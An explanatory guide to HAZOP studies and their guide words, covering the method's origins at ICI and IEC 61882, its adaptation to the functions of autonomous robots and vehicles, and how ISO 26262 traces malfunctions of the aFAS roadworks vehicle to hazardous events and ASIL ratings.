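# HAZOP Guide Words for Autonomous Robots: Finding Malfunctions and Their Hazards, with Emergency-Stop Failure as the Example

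## What is a HAZOP study, and what do its guide words do?

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured review in which a team searches a design for ways it could go wrong. The team divides the system into parts, states what each part should do, and then applies short prompts called guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "late", to each statement. For example, when the team applies "no" to "flow", it works out what could stop the flow in a pipe and what would happen next. The "operability" in the name covers problems that hurt nobody, such as a spoiled batch. Chemical engineers devised the method for process plants, and engineers have since applied it to trains, medical devices, software and autonomous robots.

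### Where the method came from

HAZOP began with a complaint at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then a large British chemical company, that the quality of its plant reviews depended too heavily on who was on the review team. ASEMS's *HAZOP*, safety guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, places this in the early 1960s and credits the remedy to ICI's experts in method study, a technique for improving work by questioning it step by step. *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (Crawley, 2018) dates the first attempt, on the design of a phenol plant, to 1964. ICI was building much bigger plants at the time and having trouble with them. One took about three years to reach full capacity, and ICI abandoned another within six months of startup. In 1968 Ron Fawcett and Frank Mitchell led the first trial of the full method, on a boiler plant.

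Lawley of ICI published the first paper on HAZOP in 1974, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *HAZOP*. That year an explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in England killed 28 people. Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*, trace the disaster to a leaking bypass line, a change to the plant that nobody had fully assessed. HAZOP then spread through the chemical industry, and the Chemical Industries Association issued a guide to it in 1977.

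The current HAZOP standard is IEC 61882, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its second edition, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), replaced a 2001 text that the British standards body reprinted word for word as BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001). The core method is the same in both editions, and the changes are mostly to vocabulary. For instance, the "elements" of a part became its "properties".

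### Working through one part

Before starting, the team needs an accurate description of the system, usually a set of drawings. The study leader then picks one part of the system. A part, which process engineers call a node, can be a length of pipe, a signal in a control system, or one step in a procedure. The team uses small parts if the system is complex or dangerous, but can use larger ones to finish sooner if it is simple.

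ASEMS works through the example of a tanker refuelling a ship at sea. The part under study is the line between the two, with its pump, filter, hose and hand-operated valves.

The design intent comes next, which IEC defines as the designer's "desired, or specified range of behaviour". Here the intent is to pump fuel from the tanker to the ship's tank at 500 litres a minute and no more than 3 bar above atmospheric pressure. The team breaks this intent into properties, such as flow, pressure and temperature. IEC acknowledges that the choice of properties is partly subjective, since several sets might describe the same part equally well.

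The team then combines one property with one guide word to form a deviation, such as "no flow" from "no" and "flow". Before going further, the team decides whether the deviation is credible, and it passes over the many that are not. In one of BSI's examples, a worker has to put 12 kg of powder into a blender. The team dismisses the deviation "no powder" because the worker would see that the blender was nearly empty.

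For a credible deviation the team looks for causes and consequences, notes the safeguards that already exist, and agrees any action. The result is a row in a worksheet. This is the row for a closed valve on the refuelling line:

| Guide word | Property | Deviation | Cause | Consequences | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Flow | No flow of fuel | Hand valve on the pump inlet is closed | No fuel reaches the ship. The pump runs dry, which could damage it and leak fuel into the sea, with a fire if there is an ignition source | Operator's knowledge and training; a local stop button for use if the pump leaks or is noisy | Fit a cut-out that stops the pump when it runs dry |

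A closed valve on the other side of the pump also causes "no flow", but it gets its own row because each cause may need a different remedy. With that valve closed, the pump has no outlet and could overheat, so the team recommends a checklist of valve positions for the operator.

BSI tells teams to record a hazard and its causes even where an alarm or other protection already exists, and to name the person responsible for any follow-up. Mocellin and colleagues go further and have the team judge the consequences as if the existing protection were absent. That seems safer, since a team that counts on a safeguard from the start won't learn how much depends on it.

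The team repeats these steps for the next guide word, then the next property, then the next part. It can also apply one guide word to every property before moving to the next guide word, which in principle should give the same results. Some teams record every combination they consider. Others record only the problems they find, which shortens the file but leaves an auditor with little evidence that the search was thorough.

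### The people in the room

BSI recommends a team of at least four people and rarely more than seven, because a larger team works more slowly. The study leader should have experience of HAZOP and no close tie to the design team. A recorder keeps the worksheet. The designer explains how the system would respond to a deviation, and a user explains what that would mean in daily operation. Specialists and someone from maintenance join as the subject requires.

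Much depends on the leader. Crawley wants a leader who challenges what people say but never supplies the answer, even when the leader has seen the same accident scenario before, and who notices when an engineer quietly shakes their head. He also warns that mental fatigue can hit a team in under five minutes. When it does, the leader should stop, even halfway through a part. A HAZOP therefore still depends on who takes part, which was the complaint that led to the method, but with the guide words every team must at least cover the same ground.

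### The eleven guide words

IEC lists seven basic guide words and four more for time and sequence. It offers them as examples, and a team may add others if it chooses them before the sessions begin.

| Guide word | Meaning | Example in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| No | Complete negation of the intent | No flow |
| More | Increase in quantity | Higher temperature |
| Less | Decrease in quantity | Lower flow rate |
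| As well as | The whole intent, plus something extra | Impurities in the fluid |
| Part of | Only some of the intent | An incomplete transfer of fluid |
| Reverse | Logical opposite of the intent | Fluid runs backwards |
| Other than | Complete substitution | The wrong material arrives |
| Early | Too soon by the clock | Cooling starts ahead of time |
| Late | Too late by the clock | Cooling starts behind time |
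| Before | Too soon in a sequence | Heating comes ahead of a step it should follow |
| After | Too late in a sequence | Mixing comes behind a step it should precede |

The last four guide words separate errors in clock time (early, late) from errors in sequence (before, after). If one step overruns, the next can happen late but still be in the right order.

BSI illustrates the guide words with a reactor. Two pumps feed materials A and B into it, and A must always be in excess or the mixture may explode. The design intent for A's pipe is therefore to transfer A continuously, at a higher rate than B. "More" transfer of A wastes some material and may lower the yield. "Less" or "no" transfer of A can cause an explosion. "Reverse" would send the reactor's contents back into A's supply tank. Four properties (material, activity, source and destination) and eleven guide words give 44 combinations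 for this one pipe, and the sample worksheet has twelve entries.

The same failure can fall under more than one guide word. ASEMS enters a burst fuel hose under "more flow". Mocellin and colleagues list a leak or rupture among the causes of "no flow", and BSI puts a broken pipe under "other than", because the material ends up somewhere other than the reactor. This overlap takes extra time, but it gives a team more than one chance to think of a failure.

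Adding guide words does not always improve a study. A very specific word can narrow the discussion, while a very general one gives the team little guidance. Crawley recalls that in the 1980s leaders tended to read out every guide word for every property, even when the combination had no meaning, and teams came to object if one was left out. Under the current standard, the leader generally chooses the applicable combinations beforehand. Some studies use much shorter lists. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026), which covers self-driving vehicles in a depot, uses four guide words.

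### From a deviation to an injury

A plant's HAZOP worksheet uses one column for everything from the first disturbance to a resulting fire. For a moving robot, it helps to split that column, because the same misbehaviour may be harmless in an empty hall and deadly in a crowded one. The usual terms for the separate parts come largely from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles.

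Combining a guide word with a property of a function gives a deviation, which is only hypothetical at first. It becomes a malfunction if it can occur in the robot, either through a fault or through behavior the designers did not intend. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can make a component or system fail. For example, a cracked sensor is a fault that can cause a malfunction, such as swerving.

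A vehicle-level hazard is a dangerous behaviour of the whole robot that results from one or more malfunctions. *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020) explains that ISO 26262 requires analysts to define hazards at this level so that they can rate the possible consequences. ISO 26262 also defines hazards more narrowly than the IEC's HAZOP standard, which includes any source of potential harm. It covers only hazards that arise from malfunctioning behaviour, and excludes electric shock, fire and similar hazards unless a malfunction directly causes them.

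A hazard can injure someone only in certain circumstances. In *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues (2018) used an adapted HAZOP to find the malfunctions of a driverless vehicle that protects road workers, and combined the results with scenes. A scene is the robot's surroundings and its own state at one moment, including people, obstacles and speed. A hazardous event is a vehicle-level hazard together with a scene in which it can injure someone. It can lead to harm, which is the injury itself. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) uses "hazardous scenario" instead of "hazardous event", because "event" might mean either an instant or a stretch of time.

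For an imaginary hospital delivery robot, applying the guide word "more" to steering angle gives too much steering (deviation). A faulty angle sensor makes the robot actually steer too far (malfunction), so it leaves its path along the corridor (vehicle-level hazard). This happens while a patient on crutches is walking beside it (hazardous event), and the robot knocks the patient down and breaks their hip (harm).

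### How HAZOP differs from FMEA and fault trees

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst starts with a component, supposes it fails in a particular way, and traces the effects through to the whole system. A HAZOP team starts with a deviation and works both back to its causes and forward to its consequences. It can therefore find causes other than broken components, such as an operator who forgot to open a valve.

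Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, from one unwanted event, such as an explosion, back to the failures that could cause it, alone or in combination. Someone must first identify that event, and a HAZOP is one way to do so. The fault tree can then cover combinations of failures, which ASEMS counts among HAZOP's weak points.

The methods also suit different stages of a project. BSI recommends doing a HAZOP just before the design is final, when the drawings are detailed enough to answer the team's questions. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, chose HAZOP for robots because teams can use it at the start of development, and regards FMEA-type methods and fault trees as tools for later stages. Guiochet's analysis can start earlier because it applies the guide words to descriptions of the robot's tasks, which exist long before detailed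 drawings.

### The assumption underneath

HAZOP is based on the assumption that danger comes from departures from a stated intent. This is a good working assumption in a chemical plant, because the engineers know fairly exactly what each pipe should carry and at what rate. But it makes the study depend on how well the intent is stated. If the intent for A's pipe had been simply "transfer A", without "at a rate greater than B", the team could still have traced "no" transfer to an explosion. But they could not have learned from the statement that a reduced flow of A becomes dangerous once it no longer exceeds the flow of B. If an activity is missing from the description, the team doesn't examine it. Under both editions of the standard, verifying the design intent is also outside the study, although the leader should make sure the intent is sound enough to work from.

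A completed worksheet does not prove that the team has found every problem, although ASEMS credits the guide words with "complete coverage of all possible problems". A team can fill every cell of the matrix and still miss a cause that none of its members thought of, or a hazard that arises only when several parts interact. BSI says that neither HAZOP nor any other technique can guarantee complete coverage, and Mocellin and colleagues warn that HAZOP's formal structure gives people a false sense that the analysis is comprehensive.

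Some critics reject this assumption. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) criticises the tradition of explaining accidents as chains of failures and deviations, and argues that complex, tightly coupled systems now suffer other kinds of losses. Suppose, for example, that a robot's stated intent is to stay half a metre away from people, and it always does. The guide words help a team find ways the robot might come closer, but they help much less with noticing that half a metre is too close.

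## How are the guide words fitted to a robot's functions?

In a chemical plant, a team combines guide words with physical quantities such as flow and pressure. For a robot, engineers apply the guide words to functions instead, because whether the robot runs into someone depends on whether it perceives an obstacle, plans a path around it, limits its speed and brakes in time. A team can learn little about that risk from "more current" in the motors, but it can easily picture "no braking", "less braking" and "late braking" and work out the causes and consequences of each.

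IEC's HAZOP standard lets a team describe a part of a system as an input from a source, an activity, and an output to a destination. For a robot's brakes, the input is a stop command from the planning software, the activity is turning that command into braking force, and the output is the force at the wheels. The team can then ask what happens if the command never comes, if the force is too weak, or if the force reaches only the left wheels, making the robot swerve.

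Seward, Bradley and Margrave (1994), in *Hazard Analysis Techniques for Mobile Construction Robots*, tried a different adaptation for a robot excavator. It could swing its arm and cab through a full circle, at about a quarter turn per second, with no barrier between it and the workers on site. They thought that basic HAZOP was better suited to existing technology and continuous chemical processes, and proposed using kinds of harm, such as crushing, trapping and electrocution, as the guide words, then tracing the causes with fault trees. This works for harms known from similar machines, but it gives less help with the robot's own decisions. For example, "crushing" draws attention to the swinging arm but doesn't prompt anyone to ask what happens if the software misjudges where the trench is.

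### Starting before the hardware is chosen

The function "detect a person in the path" is the same whether the robot uses a camera, a laser scanner or radar. A team can therefore analyse it once someone has written down what the robot should do. ISO 26262 allows this in a passage that Bagschik and colleagues quote: "the detailed design of the item does not necessarily need to be known".

Changes are also cheaper at this stage. If the team finds that a late detection leaves the robot no room to stop, the designers can still lower the top speed or choose a longer-range sensor.

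Causes are harder to list this early because they depend on the equipment. Glare, for example, can blind a camera but not a radar. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, would therefore wait to analyse a vehicle's perception system until its designers have chosen the sensors and the machine-learning approach. They assume that someone has already analysed the hazards of the whole vehicle. A project can study the functions early and the equipment later.

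The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, published an early study of this kind in 2018. It covered a generic system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane, and the analysts assumed no backup sensors or other safety measures. They recommended a further analysis once designers add such measures, partly because the measures themselves can introduce new hazards.

### The aFAS skill graph

A German project called aFAS developed the driverless vehicle for roadworks. It follows a leading vehicle along the hard shoulder of a motorway, usually about 100 metres behind, and drives itself at no more than 10 km/h. Bagschik and colleagues noted that the HAZOP standard has no guide words for the specific tasks of an automated vehicle. They wrote their own and applied them to a model called a skill graph.

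A skill is an activity that the vehicle must be able to perform, described without saying what equipment performs it. The graph has one skill at the top that covers everything the vehicle does. The main tasks, such as following the leading vehicle, are below it, and the skills that each task depends on are below those. For example, following a lane depends on perceiving the lane and on controlling the vehicle's motion. Selecting the relevant object depends on perceiving objects and the edges of the hard shoulder, because the vehicle has to know which objects are in its way. Sensors, actuators and the controls that people use are at the bottom.

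*Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles* (2017) describes such graphs as modelled on the human driving task. It also attaches requirements to the skills, so the graph shows how well the vehicle must perform each one. A HAZOP team needs this information because it can't judge what is "too large" without knowing the right size.

The aFAS team gave each skill properties. For perceiving objects, these included an object's relative position, extent and speed. The team then used a separate list of guide words for each of three kinds of skill:

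| Kind of skill | Example | Guide words |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Perceive objects | No, nonexistent, erroneous, too large, too small |
| Planning | Plan a trajectory | Not relevant, relevant … not, conflicting, physically not possible |
| Action | Accelerate the vehicle | Absent, wrong, unattended, too large, too small |

A property fills the gap in "relevant … not", as in "relevant object not considered". "Unattended" seems to describe an action that nobody commanded.

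The planning list shows why separate lists can help. Bagschik and colleagues combined the skill of planning a trajectory with the property "turn rate" and the guide word "physically not possible", which gave the malfunction of planning a turn that the vehicle cannot make. A vehicle that tries to follow this plan may run wide even though its sensors, steering and brakes all work. A team could also find this malfunction from "more turn rate", but it might consider only a turn that is sharper than intended.

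The team identified 16 functions with 37 malfunctions. None of its lists has a word for "early" or "late". Even at 10 km/h the vehicle covers nearly three metres a second, so a delayed reaction could matter. "Wrong" or "erroneous" might cover a delay, but only if someone on the team thinks of it. Bagschik and colleagues say their categories fit a vehicle with limited tasks, and a vehicle with a wider range of tasks may need more detailed ones.

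Drawing the graph also takes judgement. Jatzkowski, Menzel and colleagues (2021), in *A Knowledge-based Approach for the Automatic Construction of Skill Graphs*, describe a manual process with "little to no guidelines". Mistakes are especially likely when the vehicle's intended operating conditions change and someone has to update every affected skill. The paper proposes putting the experts' knowledge into a database and generating the graphs from it. The job is very large for public roads, where a vehicle needs far more abilities than a robot that stays in one warehouse. *How to Drive* (2024) reported that nobody had yet made available a graph of all the abilities a vehicle needs on public roads.

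### A warehouse robot, word by word

Suppose a robot carries crates through a warehouse where people also work. Two of its functions are to detect a person in its path and to keep its speed below the limit. The team first has to state the design intent of each:

- The robot reports every person in its path within 5 metres, with their distance and walking direction, no more than 0.2 seconds after they come into range.
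- The robot stays below 1.5 metres per second in the storage aisles and 0.5 in the packing area, and changes its limit at the boundary.

The team then applies all eleven standard guide words to both functions.

| Guide word | Detect a person in the path | Keep speed below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| No | Robot misses the person and drives on | Robot applies no limit and can reach its motors' top speed |
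| More | Robot places the person farther away than they are and brakes too late | Robot applies too high a limit |
| Less | Robot places the person nearer than they are and stops too soon | Robot applies too low a limit and holds up work |
| As well as | Robot reports a person who isn't there and brakes hard, which could throw off its crates | Dropped: the limit is a single number, with nothing to add to it |
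| Part of | Robot reports one of two people, and steers around that person into the other | Robot applies the limit when driving forwards but not in reverse |
| Reverse | Robot reports an approaching person as walking away and doesn't slow down | Merged with "more": a robot that treats the limit as a minimum is also too fast |
| Other than | Robot mistakes the person for a crate and passes too close | Merged with "more" and "less": a wrong limit is either too high or too low |
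| Early | Merged with "as well as": robot reacts to someone who isn't in its path yet | Robot speeds up before it has left the packing area |
| Late | Robot reports the person when there is no longer room to stop | Robot enters the packing area at aisle speed and slows down afterwards |
| Before | Dropped: the order in which the robot detects people doesn't matter here | Merged with "early" |
| After | Dropped for the same reason | Merged with "late" |

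Of the 22 combinations, the team keeps 14 and drops or merges the other eight. These results depend on how the design intent is stated. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) points out that "more" doesn't apply to a function with only two possible outputs. If the robot reported only "person" or "no person", the team would have to drop "more" and "less" from the first column as well. Both guide words are useful here because the design intent includes a distance.

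The first column partly follows Molloy and McDermid, who tested each standard guide word on camera-based perception. They dropped "before" and "after" because they cared about what is in the vehicle's picture of its surroundings, not the order in which it got there. They also found so much overlap between "no", "more", "less", "as well as" and "part of" that teams might eventually need only two prompts, one for a missed object and one for a false detection. Using only those two would hide a difference that matters for the warehouse robot. If it misses everyone, it drives straight on, but if it misses one of two people, it may steer into that person while avoiding the other.

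Some of the remaining deviations, such as a limit that is too low, are mostly a nuisance. They still belong in the worksheet because HAZOP covers operability and because workers may be tempted to override a robot that keeps stopping for no reason.

Even eleven guide words don't cover every malfunction. Molloy and McDermid added "intermittent", for an object that the vehicle detects, loses and detects again. Their example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Its software kept changing its classification of her, and discarded the record of her movement each time. A team could treat intermittent detection as a special case of "no", but might then consider only people the car never detects. NHTSA's analysts used another extra guide word, "locked", for an output that stays the same when it should change. For the warehouse robot, "locked" would prompt the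 team to consider a frozen camera image that keeps showing an empty aisle.

### What the choice of list decides

A short list of guide words can save a team a lot of time. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* uses four: "loss of function", "more than intended", "less than intended" and "intermittent". For the warehouse robot, the first three would lead directly to only six of the 14 deviations in the table. None of the four corresponds to the other eight, which include a late detection, a false detection and a person mistaken for a crate. "Intermittent" would add the flickering detection, which is missing from the table.

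Experienced analysts can fill some of these gaps. The depot study lists unintended acceleration as a hazard, although none of its four guide words covers unrequested actions. It also lists a delayed update to a vehicle's route, which the analysts attributed to intermittent communication. But it lists the emergency stop only as "unavailable" and has no entry for a stop that comes too late.

The same study also contains a timing error. It requires a vehicle to stop if communication is delayed by more than three seconds, on the grounds that a vehicle at 15 mph travels 10 metres in that time, which is also the range of its own sensors. The correct distance is about 20 metres. Applying the guide word "late" to this requirement would have given the analysts a reason to check the calculation.

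Longer lists of guide words produce more malfunctions to sort through. NHTSA's analysts applied seven guide words to 24 functions and recorded 153 malfunctions, or more than six per function. They judged that 113 of these could lead to a hazard, but found only five different hazards among them. None of the six malfunctions recorded for the function "store data" was judged hazardous.

The number of guide words is also a poor guide to what a list covers:

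| List | Number of guide words | For an action at the wrong time | For something nobody asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC | 11 | Early, late, before, after | As well as, in some cases |
| Molloy and McDermid | 10 | Early, late | As well as (a false detection) |
| *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* | 8 | Early, late | Unintended |
| NHTSA | 7 | None | Not requested |
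| Bagschik and colleagues | 4 or 5 for each kind of skill | None | Nonexistent, unattended |
| *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* | 4 | None | None |

NHTSA's analysts also used STPA, a method that examines control commands, to ask whether each command could start too soon or too late. This gave them a second way to find timing problems, which a team using only HAZOP does not have.

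The eight-word list looks like a good starting point for a mobile robot. Its words are "no", "unintended", "early", "late", "more", "less", "inverted" and "intermittent". It lacks "other than", so a team should add it for any function that has to distinguish people from objects.

### How finely to divide the functions

The number of functions affects the workload as much as the number of guide words does. NHTSA's analysts listed detecting the left lane marking and detecting the right one as separate functions, with seven malfunctions each. Combining them into one function would have roughly halved that work, but the team might then have overlooked the case where a car fails to detect only one marking.

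*Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* proposes starting with a much coarser division, into six deviations in the motion of the whole vehicle. Acceleration, braking or a change of direction can each be missing when the vehicle needs it, or happen improperly. The paper starts there because different malfunctions can look the same from the outside. In its example, a car on a two-lane road turns into the opposite lane, and any of nine listed malfunctions could be the cause, including inaccurate lane detection, poor planning and faulty steering signals.

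This removes many duplicates, and it can include dangerous movements that no single malfunction would cause. But an engineer can't tell from "improper change of direction" whether to improve the lane detection or the steering, so the team still needs the finer functions when it looks for causes and remedies.

IEC advises making parts small enough that the team can adequately define what each one should do. "Detect a person in the path" may be too broad, because it combines finding people with working out where the robot is about to go. A robot could locate a person correctly but predict a left turn when it is about to turn right, and so treat that person as out of its way. In the table above, this would be one more cause of "no". If the team makes "predict the robot's own path" a separate function, it can apply the guide words to that function separately.

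Molloy and McDermid warn that the number of combinations can become unmanageable. They recommend choosing a suitable level of detail and noting when a guide word gives the same result as an earlier one, so that the team needn't analyse it again.

### Does the exact list matter?

There is no set procedure for adapting guide words to a new field. Guiochet acknowledges this as a limitation of HAZOP and adds that the results may be questionable if a list of guide words is too long or too short. The adaptation depends on the expertise of whoever does it.

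Other studies describe a similar dependence on the analyst. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) treats each part as an operational function, as the aFAS team did, but relies on expert knowledge to define its properties. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) redefines the guide words of SHARD, a software variant of HAZOP, for a robot's sensing, decisions and actions, but says the result still depends on how creatively the analysts apply them. NHTSA's analysts caution that their list of 153 malfunctions is not exhaustive and depends on how they defined the functions, how they interpreted the guide words, and their judgement. Two competent teams could therefore produce quite different worksheets for the same robot.

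Analysts who choose different guide words could still find the same hazards, according to Guiochet. In three robot projects, different guide words often led to the same hazard. Guiochet doesn't see this as a problem because the aim is to list the hazards, and which guide word led to each one is "of no real importance".

NHTSA's results support this. For the function that calculates how much to steer back towards the centre of the lane, seven guide words gave seven malfunctions but only two hazards: too little steering and too much. "Loss" and "more" would have been enough to find both.

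But two malfunctions with the same hazard may need different remedies. Both "more" and "not requested" lead to too much steering. With "more", the car calculates too large a correction, and a cap on the steering force would help. With "not requested", the car corrects its course when it is already in the right place. That correction could be of normal size and pass under the cap, so the designers need a separate check on the car's position. A shorter list could have led the designers to the same hazards but left them unaware of one of these malfunctions.

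A team also cannot easily tell in advance which guide words it can do without. In Guiochet's study of a factory robot with an arm, the analyst applied guide words to the conditions for each task, such as what must be true before the robot starts. "Other than" gave a meaningful deviation in all 95 cases, and "late" in only 3 of 39. Yet "late" is essential for a function such as braking. Guiochet also kept some guide words that the analyst never used in that project, because they might apply to another robot.

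None of this shows how much a team loses by using a shorter list. Guiochet compared the method with a different kind of hazard analysis, not with the same method using other guide words. A direct test would have separate teams analyse one robot with different lists and compare the hazards and causes they find. Without such a test, a team can try its list on two or three functions before the sessions begin, while IEC's rules still allow it to add guide words. If it knows of a deviation that none of the guide words would bring to mind, such as a robot moving off without a command, it should add a guide word for it.

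## How is a malfunction traced to a hazard of the whole vehicle?

The guide words help a HAZOP team find a malfunction such as unintended braking, but the team must look at the driving situation to judge how serious it is. If the aFAS roadworks vehicle brakes unintentionally while a worker is driving it along a motorway at up to 90 km/h, the car behind may run into it. If the same thing happens while the vehicle is driving itself along the hard shoulder at 10 km/h, it stops there with its warning device on. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, the project's full safety analysis, requires strong protection against the first case and lists the second as "No Hazard".

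To judge how severe a malfunction is, the team first works out what the whole vehicle would do because of it. This behavior is the vehicle-level hazard. The team then places the hazard in an operating mode and a scene, and only then can it judge who might get hurt and how badly. In ISO 26262, this work is part of the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which identifies and rates hazardous events.

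An operating mode is a setting that determines which functions are active. The aFAS vehicle has four:

- **Manual Mode:** a person drives it like an ordinary truck.
- **Safe Halt:** it stops in the shortest possible distance, or stays where it is.
- **Follow Mode:** it follows the leading vehicle along the hard shoulder.
- **Coupled Mode:** it closes up to about 10 metres to pass the lanes where traffic joins or leaves the motorway, and relies mainly on motion data that the leading vehicle sends by radio.

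### Several malfunctions, one hazard

Many of the malfunctions in the aFAS analysis end with the vehicle leaving the hard shoulder and drifting into the right-hand lane of the motorway, where traffic is passing at full speed.

| Malfunction | How the vehicle ends up in the right-hand lane |
|---|---|
| It switches from Safe Halt to Manual Mode with nobody at the wheel | It starts to roll on a slope |
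| It accelerates slowly during Safe Halt | It rolls off in the same way |
| It exceeds 12 km/h while driving itself | Its steering control, designed for lower speeds, may start to swing from side to side |
| It doesn't follow the hard shoulder | It drifts across the lane marking |
| The display shows the wrong operating mode | It sets off late after the leading vehicle and enters a joining or leaving lane in a mode that can't handle it |
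| It mistakes another vehicle for the leading one | It follows that vehicle past the point where it should have stopped |

Grouping the malfunctions like this saves work, because the team can analyse the collision once and reuse most of the reasoning. It also helps the team find protections that don't depend on the cause. For example, an independent check that the vehicle is still on the hard shoulder could catch several of these malfunctions, as well as others that nobody has thought of.

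One malfunction can also lead to several hazards. A vehicle that fails to stop may roll into traffic or into a person standing in front of it. The team therefore has to keep tracing a malfunction after it finds the first hazard.

### Combining modes, malfunctions and scenes

To collect hazardous events, Bagschik and colleagues built a database that combined every operating mode with every malfunction and every scene. They doubted that brainstorming would cover the variety of situations their vehicle could meet, and they had no accident record to consult because the vehicle was the first of its type.

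They described the scenes coarsely. The hard shoulder could be empty or hold either a solid object, such as a car, or a "vulnerable" one, meaning a person or an animal. The vehicle could be standing still or driving at 10 or 80 km/h. The weather, road width and road curvature were each either within the vehicle's limits or outside them.

With 37 malfunctions, this gave 5,328 combinations for each mode. The database then filtered out the irrelevant ones, and a team of experts judged whether each of the rest was hazardous:

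| Operating mode | Combinations | Relevant | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual Mode | 5,328 | 373 | 238 |
| Safe Halt | 5,328 | 344 | 105 |
| Follow Mode | 5,328 | 377 | 170 |
| Coupled Mode | 5,328 | 368 | 237 |
| Total | 21,312 | 1,462 | 750 |

The filter removed about 93% of the combinations, and the experts judged just over half of the rest to be hazardous. The hazardous share was lowest in Safe Halt, at 31%, probably because the vehicle has stopped or is about to stop.

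In one hazardous event, the vehicle is in Follow Mode, driving at 10 km/h, with traffic moving in the next lane. The road and weather are within the vehicle's limits. A person or animal is on the hard shoulder ahead. The function is "select relevant object" and the malfunction is "relevant object not considered", so the vehicle doesn't stop and injures the person or animal. If the hard shoulder were empty, the same malfunction would have no effect, and the database would drop the combination.

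Some combinations were excluded because the operating mode doesn't use the function. Safe Halt, for instance, doesn't use lane or object perception. Others were excluded because they were impossible in their operating mode, such as driving at 80 km/h without a driver.

Bagschik and colleagues also discarded every event that involves more than one failure, a rule they took from ISO 26262. They counted leaving the vehicle's operating limits as one such failure. The rule keeps the work manageable. Thirty-seven malfunctions form 666 possible pairs, so a database of double malfunctions would have started with 18 times as many combinations.

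Unrelated failures rarely happen at the same moment, so the rule loses little by excluding such combinations. But some failures make others more likely. For example, rain heavier than the vehicle's limits can also cause it to miss a person, and the rule excludes that combination too. The project's later HARA did include one kind of double failure, in which the vehicle leaves its operating limits and then fails to switch to Safe Halt.

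Bagschik and colleagues say they cannot prove their list of events is complete, and they know of no measure of completeness. They planned to compare the resulting hazards with a list drawn up by experts. The database can only combine the options it contains, which allow the hard shoulder to hold a solid object or a vulnerable one, but not both. These options can't fully describe an event in the later HARA, in which a person is standing between the vehicle and a broken-down car.

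The method also produces many near-duplicates. Road width, for example, doesn't affect how the vehicle accelerates, but the database still lists the wide and narrow versions of a scene separately. Bagschik and colleagues suggest grouping equivalent scenes, but someone would then have to show that the grouping hadn't removed any dangerous events.

### How ISO 26262 rates an event

Analysts rate each hazardous event on three scales:

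| Class | Severity (S): how bad is the injury? | Exposure (E): how common is the scene? | Controllability (C): can people avoid the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Almost inconceivable | Yes, in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate | Very rare | Easily: at least 99% of people can |
| 2 | Severe, but survival is probable | Under 1% of operating time | Normally: at least 90% can |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal | 1–10% of operating time | With difficulty or not at all: fewer than 90% can |
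| 4 | – | Over 10% of operating time | – |

Exposure describes the scene, not the malfunction. The analysts assume the malfunction has happened and ask how much of the time the vehicle is in a place where it would matter. They can also judge exposure by how often the scene occurs, for example on every trip.

The three classes together determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A (lowest) to D (highest) and sets how rigorously engineers must develop the parts involved. Below A is QM, for "quality management", where ordinary quality procedures are enough. The standard assigns the level with a table, but adding the three class numbers gives the same result: 7 is ASIL A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D. Anything lower is QM, as is any event with a zero on one of the scales.

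Take the event in which the vehicle is in Follow Mode and doesn't follow the hard shoulder while cars are passing in the right-hand lane:

1. **Severity:** a car at motorway speed hits a vehicle that is barely moving. Someone could die, so the class is S3.
2. **Exposure:** the vehicle drives along the hard shoulder beside traffic every time it goes out, so the class is E4.
3. **Controllability:** it drifts sideways at about 0.4 metres per second, so it takes two and a half seconds to move one metre. Drivers can see it and can easily brake or steer around it, so the class is C1.

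The sum is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, which gives ASIL B.

The aFAS team rated the same drift separately for a convoy of trucks. The first truck swerves around the vehicle, and the second truck sees it late because the first was hiding it. That makes the event harder to control (C2), but the team expected the vehicles only to brush against each other (S2). The sum is again 8. These are some of the team's other ratings:

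| Hazardous event | S | E | C | Sum | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The steering turns beyond its permitted angle while the vehicle drives itself | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| The vehicle brakes fully without a command in Manual Mode, with its anti-lock system working | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 | ASIL C |
| The display shows the wrong mode and the vehicle drifts into traffic | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | ASIL A |
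| The vehicle doesn't react to a stopped car with a person in front of it | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | QM |
| The vehicle follows the wrong leading vehicle into car traffic | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | QM |

The last of these leads to the same drift as the worked example, with the same severity and controllability. The team rated it lower because another vehicle rarely drives slowly along the hard shoulder long enough for the aFAS vehicle to follow it. The rating therefore applies to the event, not to the malfunction or the hazard alone.

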